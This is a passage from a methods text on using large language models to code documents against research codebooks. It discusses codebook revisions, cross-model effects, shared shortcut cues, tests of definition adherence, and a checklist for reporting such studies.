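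Tai and Li tried this with Llama-3.3-70B and the codebook for political violence in Pakistan. Of the events labelled "Other", the model classified only 42% correctly and called 30% assassinations. The codebook defined "Other" mainly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere, and one of its notes allowed a body with bullet wounds to count as an assassination even if nothing showed that the killer had singled out the victim. They rewrote both entries. On new texts, the F1 score for "Other" rose from 42.9 to 53.5 (interval for the gain: 3.1 to 18.5 points), but macro-F1 across all 12 labels barely changed, so an overall score alone would have hidden most of the improvement.

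They did not rewrite the rule for another label the model often missed, government attacks on civilians, because the human labels were inconsistent. Nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different labels. Rewriting the rule to fit those labels might have raised the score without making the rule any clearer.

A rule that fixes one model's errors can cause errors in another. Tai and Li revised a codebook about politicians who claim credit for decisions at European summits, basing the revision on Gemma-4-31B's errors. The revision raised Gemma's F1 on the revised label by 4.4 points, but lowered Llama's by 2.9 points and Llama's macro-F1 by 3.5. The difference may not be due to size, since the two models come from different families.

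The audit shows whether a rule is clear enough to apply, but not whether a model that gives the right label has applied it. Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that agreement with people can't show this either, because models and people may rely on the same misleading cue. In one study he cites, ChatGPT and human raters scored speed-dating transcripts for romantic attraction. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters had exchanged contact details. Both had treated negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

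Pita proposes splitting a concept into yes-or-no questions and requiring a quotation from the text to support each answer. An explicit rule, with weights fitted to human labels, then combines the answers. If a hate speech classifier gave almost all the weight to whether the language was hostile and almost none to whether it attacked a group's identity, it would be detecting hostility rather than hate speech, even if it agreed closely with the annotators.

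This would make some shortcuts visible, but Pita has not yet published a demonstration, and a model could also use shortcuts to answer the separate questions. In experiments by Paschalides and colleagues, splitting a definition lowered agreement more often than it raised it, so the version of the classifier that is easier to inspect may be less accurate.

A more direct test of adherence is to give the model two reasonable definitions and texts that people have labelled under both. The researcher counts how often the model's label changes when the correct label changes, and how often it stays the same when the correct label does. Swapping definitions is a more artificial test. The paraphrase floor measures how many labels change because of wording alone. Paschalides and colleagues suggest adding human labels for each condition in a definition, which would show where the model goes wrong.

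Researchers can also check whether the model understands the definition. Mamaev and colleagues asked their three models what each protest and assassination definition required, without giving them a text to label, and each model answered 48 or 49 of the 50 questions correctly. A model that passes this check and still mislabels texts probably understands the definition but has trouble applying it.

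### What a study should report

- The full text of every prompt, including the exemplars and their order, with the exact model version and settings.
- The score for every combination of prompt parts, wording and exemplar draw, not only the best one.
- The number of texts that each addition corrected and spoiled, with a paired interval and the total number of comparisons.
- For any claim about model size, the difference between the effects in the different models, with its own interval.
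- The share of missing, cut-off and impossible labels under each prompt, with a sample of the raw answers.
- Separate results for ordinary texts, test suites and definition adherence.
- How the researchers chose the texts, and whether the models could have seen them in training.
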